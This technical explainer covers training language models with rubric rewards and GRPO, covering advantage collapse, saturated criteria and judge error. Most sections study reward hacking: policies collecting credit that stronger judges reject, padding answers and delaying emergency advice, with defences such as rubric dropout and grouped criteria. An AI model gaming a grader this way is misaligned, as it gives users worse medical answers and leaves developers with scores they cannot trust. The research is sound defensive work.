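# Keeping grading rubrics valid as the trained model improves

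## How a rubric becomes a reward and why the signal fades

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a small program can score answers by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code against tests. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice, a film script or a literature review, because these tasks have many good answers and each answer has to meet several requirements. A rubric is one way to score these answers. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and a second language model checks each answer against it.

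Rubrics come from education, where they make marking consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, distinguishes criteria by how specific they are. Some cover a whole dimension, such as coherence, and are scored on a scale, while the most specific are single yes-or-no questions. If a user asks what to do about sudden chest pain, a rubric of yes-or-no criteria could require the answer to tell the user to call an ambulance, name the warning signs, name two possible causes, explain what to do while waiting, and avoid jargon.

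Developers used such lists for testing before they used them for training. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the training signal. They had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, based on a reference answer, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the resulting scores. The best rubric variant beat a baseline that used a judge's 1-to-10 ratings, with relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse because it missed what particular prompts required.

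The source of the criteria mattered too. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, the trained model scored 35.9 percent with criteria that a model wrote from reference answers, 34.8 percent with human-written criteria, and 32.0 percent with criteria that a model wrote without references. All of these rubrics were static, meaning the criteria stayed the same throughout training.

### From verdicts to a score

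The model in training is the policy. The model that checks its answers is the judge. For each criterion *j* the judge returns a verdict $c_j$, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each criterion carries a weight $w_j$. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as a normalized weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This keeps it between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not outweigh one with seven. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that meets all but the optional one earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85.

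A criterion that describes a fault needs care with its sign. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such criteria positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer without the fault earns the points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead allows negative weights and awards the absolute value of the weight when the fault is absent, which has the same effect.

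Developers also differ in how they ask the judge to apply the rubric. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes calling the judge once per criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole rubric into a single call and ask for a verdict on each criterion. In a third method, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the rubric and gives only an overall rating. This method did best in their experiments, but it makes the rubric harder to maintain because an overall rating doesn't show which criteria have stopped distinguishing between answers.

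### From a score to an update

Most of the systems that train on rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network to predict how good an answer to a given prompt ought to be, and rewarded the policy for beating the prediction. GRPO drops that network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the average of this response group serves as the standard. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

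$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the chest-pain rubric weights its five criteria equally, at 0.2 each.

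| Scores of the four answers | Mean | Headroom | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.141 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Headroom is the distance between the group's mean and the maximum score. The table shows why it is a poor guide to whether the policy can learn anything from the prompt. Four answers at 0.6 leave plenty of room for improvement and yet produce no advantage, because GRPO works only on differences within the group. (In practice developers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so that the formula gives zero here and not zero divided by zero.)

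He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the term advantage collapse for when all answers in a group get the same score. The policy then learns nothing from the prompt, even though the judge has scored the answers and the computer time is spent. In their mathematics training, 28 to 45 percent of batches collapsed, some because every answer was wrong and others because every answer was right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found with their system RACE that with rubrics, almost all collapsed groups are at the top of the scale.

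To restore the signal, He and colleagues added invented rewards to collapsed groups so that the standard deviation was no longer zero. They report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points on mathematics. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that a simpler method, adding zeros to groups of correct answers, restored the advantages, but every variant ended up below ordinary GRPO. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in when they intervene and in whether they also treat groups of wrong answers. In both, however, every real answer in a collapsed group receives the same advantage. Reinforcing four correct solutions equally may help in mathematics, where full marks mean a right answer, but it cannot train a policy to prefer the best of four full-scoring replies about chest pain.

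### Small differences, full-sized updates

The last row of the table is in some ways more troublesome than the collapsed ones. Three answers are perfect and one misses a single criterion, so only one verdict out of twenty differs. Yet that answer gets an advantage of −1.73, larger in size than any in the group whose scores ran from 0.4 to 0.8, because advantages are divided by the group's spread. He and colleagues prove that the squared advantages in a group add up to almost exactly the number of answers, however narrow the spread, until the spread shrinks to the size of the tiny constant. Rubric scores move in steps, so they never get that close without being equal. With five equal criteria and four answers, the smallest spread above zero is the 0.087 in the table.

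If only one answer in a group of *G* falls short, its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −3.87 for the 16 answers that Gunjal and colleagues use. This value doesn't depend on the number of criteria or the weight of the missed one, so an optional criterion with a weight of 0.3 moves the policy as much as an essential one if the answers differ only on that criterion.

If the one answer marked down really did leave out the ambulance, a large update against it is useful. But if the judge overlooked the sentence, the whole update comes from a grading error, which makes a perfect answer less likely and reinforces the other three though they are no better. The same error does less harm earlier in training. If the judge wrongly denies one criterion to the best answer in the group of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the top three tie at 0.6, and the advantages become −1.73 for the weakest answer and 0.58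 for each of the others. The best answer loses its lead, but the update still makes the worst answer less likely.

Such slips are common. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-OSS-120B, a good open judge, wrongly denied credit in 3.2 percent of its verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, did so in 6.8 percent. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly denying credit at least once when grading four flawless answers on five criteria would be about one in two for GPT-OSS-120B and three in four for GPT-4o-mini. Real errors are not independent, which helps a little. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way for all four answers shifts every score equally, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the mean.

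Longer rubrics make scores less noisy because errors average out over many criteria. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that with *M* equally weighted criteria, the variance that independent judging noise adds to the score falls by a factor of *M*. This benefit vanishes near saturation. Once the true differences between answers are gone, only noise is left, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up to full size, however small averaging has made it.

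One option is to skip the division, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested with a trained reward model, whose scores are dense and noisy. Without the division, the win rate rose from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a creative-writing test. It made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Rubric scores from a fallible judge probably resemble the noisy case more than the exact one. For the group of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the advantages would shrink to 0.05 and −0.15, which reduces the effect of the lower score whether the judge's verdict was mistaken or correct. A group of four perfect scores would still produce advantages of zero.

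### What a saturated criterion still does

A criterion is saturated when every answer in the group gets full credit on it. Saturation usually arrives one criterion at a time, well before the whole group collapses. To see what a saturated criterion contributes, write each answer's distance from the group mean as a sum over the criteria:

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\left(c_{ij} - \text{mean}(c_j)\right)$$

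Here $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on answer *i* for criterion *j*, and the last mean runs over the answers. If all answers meet criterion *j*, each verdict equals the mean, so the bracket is zero. The criterion adds the same constant to every score, and the constant cancels, as Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE*.

Suppose all four answers in the group scoring 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 mention the ambulance. Removing the ambulance criterion changes the scores to 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, but the advantages stay at −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

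The criterion has no effect on the current update, but it will matter again if the policy starts to leave out the ambulance in some of its answers. The verdicts then differ, and those answers are penalized. Without the criterion, the same omission would go unpenalized. Every system that removes saturated criteria therefore risks letting the policy unlearn what is no longer checked. If the system keeps them all, the judge must go on checking them at every step.

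A criterion that every answer fails cancels in the same way. But Tian and colleagues leave such criteria unchanged, because a uniformly low score can mean that the policy has not met the requirement yet. Once one answer in a group meets it, that answer scores higher than the others on the criterion, and GRPO reinforces it.

### Three faults and their remedies

Saturation is easily confused with two other faults, judge error and an incomplete rubric. They call for different repairs.

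Saturation can occur even when the criterion is sensible and the judge applies it correctly, because the policy has learned to meet it. New criteria can fix this. If a finer criterion replaces the ambulance criterion by requiring the advice in the first sentence, and two of the four perfect answers meet it, the scores become 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, with advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. This works only if the answers differ in a way that matters and the rubric writer, the person or model that drafts the criteria, can describe the difference. Sometimes the policy has written nearly the same answer four times, so RACE measures how varied the texts are before it counts equal scores as a failure of the rubric.

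Judge error means giving credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or refusing credit for one it does. New criteria do little to reduce it, because the same judge has to apply them and finer distinctions may be harder to judge than the coarse ones they replace. The remedies are to use a stronger judge or add a second one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes scoring each answer with two judges and, when they disagree strongly, replacing the answer's reward with the group mean. This sets its advantage to zero, so it drops out of the update. Rewording the criteria can also help slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of wrongful credit was for criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Splitting these criteria into separate lines should remove some of the errors, though they did not test this.

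A lenient judge can also make a criterion look saturated when it isn't. In the same comparison of judges, the weakest candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave undeserved credit in 37 percent of its verdicts on medical answers. With such a judge, every answer in the group may get full marks on a criterion long before the policy has mastered it. A system that retires criteria when all answers get full marks would then drop that criterion while it was still useful for training.

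An incomplete rubric omits something that matters. For example, a reply on chest pain might meet all five criteria but also warn of a drug interaction that does not exist. None of the criteria concerns false statements, so even a more accurate judge would give the reply full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues found that accurate checking of the rubric did not stop the policy from getting worse in ways the rubric left out. New criteria are the right remedy here, but somebody has to notice the gap first. Scores can be well spread and far from the maximum and still rank the answers wrongly, so finding the gap requires reading the answers, preferably with attention to what the policy has recently begun to do. The rubric will never be complete, because it is far easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead.

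### When to revise, what to revise, and who does it

The idea of changing the reward as the policy changes predates rubrics. *DeepSeekMath* warned in 2024 that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and described retraining the reward model on new answers mixed with a tenth of the older data. With an evolving rubric, the developer updates the reward by editing text instead of retraining a network.

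The systems of 2025 and 2026 differ in when they revise rubrics. Some revise a shared rubric at regular intervals. EvoLM trains the policy and the rubric writer in alternating blocks of 50 steps, whereas RACE revises only after scores have stayed high and nearly equal for a while. The systems also differ in which criteria they change. RARE, the system of Tian and colleagues, replaces only criteria on which every current answer gets full marks. RLER, the training method behind the research assistant DR Tulu, keeps the initial criteria and selects among later additions by how much their scores vary.

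The new criteria may come from a strong outside model, as in RARE, which used GPT-5.4 to write replacements for a 4-billion-parameter policy. In RACE, a single model alternates between answering as the policy and writing the rubric. This removes the need for an outside writer, but the model then drafts the criteria for its own answers, and only the judge, which stays frozen throughout, is outside this loop.

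## Exploiting a fixed rubric, and defences that keep its criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what goes wrong when rubrics stay fixed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written criteria. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same criteria. Any gap between their scores and the training judge's must therefore come from the judges.

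### Credit that stronger judges reject

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge's verdicts on 300 test prompts with its verdicts 25 steps earlier and picked out the criteria that had newly gained credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of criteria newly credited and rejected by all three}}{\text{weight of criteria newly credited}}$$

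The rate describes what the policy is learning at that moment and excludes what the untrained model could already do. It is also conservative, because credit counts as exploitation only if no reference judge accepts it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no reference judge thought the answer met. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the reference judges, but under GPT-4o-mini their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

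Results on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training, confirmed the damage. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it reached 31.9 percent and ended at 31.6 percent. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

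Besides credit for partly met multi-part criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found two other common kinds of wrongful credit. In 35 percent of cases, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without its required explanation. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of error, but less often.

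The reference judges also make mistakes. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, their agreement with the experts ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the judges checking it. Some of the 15 to 28 percent of rejected credit may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain this way, because it agreed with the experts less often and its share of rejected credit grew during training.

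Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The correlation between this measure and the reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and in all four main runs the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show them how to make further training useful.

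### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A better judge removes most of the false credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that the answers could still get worse. The three reference judges compared answers from the final policy of the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model's on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Majority votes that exclude ties give 86 and 82 percent. On 304 of the 432 prompts in that count, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

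The judges who saw no rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Only completeness improved:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The make-up of the rubrics probably explains this result. About 90 percent of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9 percent went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. The answers nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations,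 and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

In the comparison without a rubric, the instructions told the judges to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Part of the reversal therefore comes from replacing a standard that ignored length with one that penalized it. The change of standard cannot explain the lower rating on factual correctness, which the judges scored separately. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, since the same policy lost only 0.24 points overall on HealthBench's prompts, compared with 1.02 here.

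### The case for leaving the criteria alone

None of this shows that the criteria had stopped being useful. At the end of the medical run with the better judge, the answers met only 43 percent of the rubric by weight. The untrained model had met about 75 percent when its prompt listed the criteria, so the policy was able to meet much of the rubric but had not yet learned to do so without seeing the criteria. Replacing criteria at that point would discard requirements that the policy could still learn to meet.

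Using a stronger judge also reduced exploitation without any change to the rubric. The medical exploitation rate stayed at or below 21 percent, whereas it had reached 65 percent with the weaker judge. Physicians can review a fixed rubric once, and scores from early and late in training remain comparable. New criteria may contain mistakes. If the policy is already making up for a missed requirement with easy points elsewhere, adding criteria gives it more easy points to collect.

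However, better judges cost more, and the judge has to grade every answer at every training step. Two methods from August and September 2026 are designed to make the existing criteria harder to exploit without a more expensive judge.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A policy can exploit a fixed criterion if the same trick earns credit at every training step. For example, opening each answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria out of the score at each step, but always keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset, because otherwise one answer could beat another just by drawing easier criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

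Dropout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and adds noise. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, the variance it adds to an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average verdict. An answer that owes its whole lead to one criterion gets four times as much variance as an answer with the same lead spread evenly over four. A trick that works on a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

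They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the "proxy" judge that supplies the reward. Every 20 steps, the model answered test prompts with unfamiliar rubrics from HealthBench-Hard in medicine and ResearchQA in science. The proxy and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token, too much to grade every training answer. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two judges' scores, and the overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the proxy accepts and the gold judge rejects.

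Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy reached its best gold score of 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because it would raise the proxy curve without making the two curves move in opposite directions.

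The next table gives the results for the largest policy. All columns except the best score are averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent or percentage points.

| Field | Criteria hidden | Best gold score | Late gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
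| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout hardly changes the best score, but it slows the decline afterwards. Yang and colleagues still saw this advantage when they extended training to two full passes through the data. The decline remains large, however. By step 600, the two science runs with dropout had lost 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks, against 21.5 without it. Keeping the best checkpoint of the run without dropout would have given 67.5 percent in science, ten points above the late average with half the criteria hidden. Finding that checkpoint takes either regular grading by an expensive judge or a cheap signal such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

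The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. One run had a late gold score of 26.2 percent and the other 23.1, while the policy without dropout had 23.2. A difference of one or two points in medicine could therefore be chance, but the seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

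Hiding too much of the rubric hurts performance. With 60 percent hidden, the late medical score was half a point below that of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. It did worst of all, with a late gold score of 27.0 percent. They suggest that these criteria may be the ones the policy is currently learning to exploit. They tested only one run of a simplified POW3R, but the concern applies to any system that selects criteria by how much their scores vary.

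Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a copy can go on rewarding the trick when the original is hidden. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together in only one step out of eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them as a unit, so the requirement is hidden half the time. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons, but in the one setting with repeated runs, the other pair of runs showed the opposite effect. The grouping also misses some duplicates. In a rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, two criteria both ask for a peak age of 2 to 3 years, yet the procedure put them in different blocks.

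### Criteria that must hold together

A second weakness is that when criteria are added up, meeting minor ones can make up for missing a vital one. For example, if five criteria are weighted equally, a reply about chest pain that meets all of them except telling the user to call an ambulance scores 0.8 out of 1. A reply that gives the ambulance advice but loses a point for jargon gets the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents evidence that policies learn to make this trade. One trained policy, answering a user in an emergency, wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising them to call 911.

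The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and scored medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with an ordinary weighted sum as the reward raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

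The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer complies with everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*. In the chest-pain rubric, one group could contain the ambulance, the warning signs and what to do while waiting, with a weight of 0.6. The other would contain naming two causes and avoiding jargon, with a weight of 0.4. A reply that omits only the ambulance now scores 0.4 instead of 0.8.

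Besides grouping the criteria, ProRubric uses a language model before training to rewrite each group as a short paragraph and add a failure clause, which describes something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. To separate the effect of grouping from the effect of the new text, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests groups that keep every criterion word for word. The table shows the main comparisons for the smaller medical policy, each averaged over three training runs.

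| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria made almost no difference. The reweighted version also removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the score. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, but asking the judge for one overall rating, which also did best for Gunjal and colleagues, worked at least as well without groups. A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so the strict all-or-nothing rule is probably not essential.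 In all the successful versions, a policy can no longer earn a fixed number of points for each criterion separately.

A test on the untrained model's answers shows the same incentive. With the weighted sum, naming an item from the rubric without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the score by 0.3. A developer can run this check on a rubric for far less than a training run.

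*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. The first paper's data support both explanations. One added criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Adding it to the ordinary rubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. This criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the gains are little evidence of improvement in other aspects of quality. They do show that the original criteria lacked something that grouping alone did not provide.

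The collapse is strongest in medicine. On a separate test with the same four criteria in every field, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy's writing in almost every pair with a clear winner. Training on a fixed rubric therefore does not always produce the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

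Even with ProRubric, medical appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. Credit still adds up across groups, so adding material raises the score, and the answers were about three times as long as before training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for tasks that combine images and text. They label some criteria essential and set the whole score to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two, so extra detail cannot make up for failing an essential criterion. Their full system beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the judge checks the criteria, so that gain does not measure the effect of the rule by itself.

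Strictness also makes learning harder at the start. If the policy meets each criterion *i* independently with probability $p_i$, a small improvement on one criterion changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

If the policy meets each of a group's five criteria 30 percent of the time, any four of them are all met in less than 1 percent of answers, so progress on the fifth earns almost nothing. Once the policy meets each criterion 90 percent of the time, the other four are all met in 66 percent of answers, and progress on the fifth earns far more than the one-fifth of the group's weight it would earn under a plain sum. When the experimenters merged all criteria into a single group, the advantage collapsed in about two thirds of the response groups because every response in them received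 the same reward.

### What happens once every criterion is met

Each of these defences works only if the answers differ on the existing criteria. If all four chest-pain replies meet all five criteria, they also meet every subset that dropout can select and every group that ProRubric can form, so their scores stay equal and their advantages stay at zero. Yu and colleagues amplify small score differences within a response group, but their formula still gives identical scores the same value.

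Shortly before that point, the defences do less than their design suggests. In the group that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the last reply misses one criterion. Dropout must keep three of the five criteria, so it can hide at most two. In 40 percent of steps it hides the missed criterion, and the group produces no update. In the other steps, the advantages are the same as without dropout. If the low score came from a judge's error, dropout reduces how often that error harms training, but not how much harm it does each time.

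Grouping may lower the last reply's score from 0.8 to 0.4, but this doesn't change the update, because the advantage of a single low answer doesn't depend on how far its score is below the others. Grouping can even remove a useful difference. A reply that omits both the ambulance and the warning signs gets the same 0.4 as one that omits only the ambulance, although a weighted sum would have given them different scores.

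Dropout and grouping also cannot add a requirement that nobody wrote, such as a penalty for the false drug-interaction warning in the chest-pain reply. A failure clause could add this penalty to the rubric, but its writer would have to foresee the fault before training begins. An overall rating might also catch the false warning, since the judge reads the whole answer, but the developer then depends on standards that the rubric does not state.

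High scores alone don't show that a rubric has reached this limit. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy that Yang and colleagues trained without dropout earned 98 percent of the available reward on its training prompts, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. On the test prompts at step 600, the same judge credited 88 percent of the criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited only 49 percent. Before rewriting a rubric that appears saturated, a developer should have a stronger judge regrade a sample. If that judge rejects much of the credit, the policy can still learn from the existing criteria under better grading. If it confirms the full marks, any further training signal has to come from differences between the answers that the rubric does not yet describe.

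## OnlineRubrics: adding criteria by comparing pairs of responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method for finding what a rubric leaves out. Throughout training, a language model compares pairs of answers and identifies differences the rubric doesn't cover. The method keeps every criterion that human annotators wrote and uses these differences to add new ones as the policy changes. It does not wait for scores to saturate before adding criteria, and it does not test whether old criteria still separate the answers.

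### From two answers to a new criterion

For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers, and a control policy answers the same prompt. The control is either the initial model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) or an earlier copy of the policy in training ($\pi_{\text{old}}$).
2. Another model, the extractor, reads the prompt, the existing rubric and one answer from each policy. It looks for differences that the rubric misses and that make one answer better, and for signs of reward hacking.
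3. The extractor turns each difference into a criterion and gives it a positive whole-number weight, judged against the existing weights. It does this for eight pairs of answers.
4. A further call to a language model merges new criteria that overlap and combines their weights.
5. The judge checks the policy's answers against the old and new criteria together.
6. GRPO updates the policy on the resulting scores.

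The instructions require the extractor to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge alone. This keeps the criteria achievable, because at least one answer already shows the desired quality. But a fault common to both answers goes unnoticed. If two replies about chest pain warn of the same nonexistent drug interaction, comparing them reveals no difference on that point. If only one reply gives the warning, the extractor still has to recognize that it is false.

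In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an economical and safe way to make 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal, a simple organic chemical. The human-written rubric has 20 criteria. Fourteen award a total of 51 points for things such as starting from glyoxal or including a valid step that forms the six-membered ring. The other six deduct points, five for chemical mistakes and one for using expensive chemicals. With the initial model as the control, OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43 points.

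Some of the added criteria fill gaps in the human rubric, such as monitoring the reaction at each stage and purifying the product. Others repeat it, since it already covered the hazards of each step, alternative routes and the use of glyoxal. The instructions for the merging step mention only the new criteria, so the extractor has to avoid repeating the old ones. It didn't do so here, so an answer that starts from glyoxal can earn 9 points for that instead of 5.

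For the variant that uses an earlier policy as the control, the same figure lists criteria about how the protein NRF1 protects nerve cells. These criteria clearly belong to another prompt and most likely appear there because of a mistake in preparing the figure.

### A bound on the effect of missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a short theorem, Proposition 1. Suppose the true quality *U* of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter. The rubric at step *t* contains only some of them and gives the reward $R_t$. If *I* is the set of missing criteria, the difference is

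$$Y = U - R_t = \sum_{i \in I} w_i c_i$$

Let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ be the direction in which the policy's parameters $\theta$ must move to make answer *o* to prompt *x* more likely. Training on a reward moves the parameters along the average of *s* times that reward. The true quality would give the gradient $g_U$, and the rubric gives $g_{R_t}$. Proposition 1 limits how far apart they can be:

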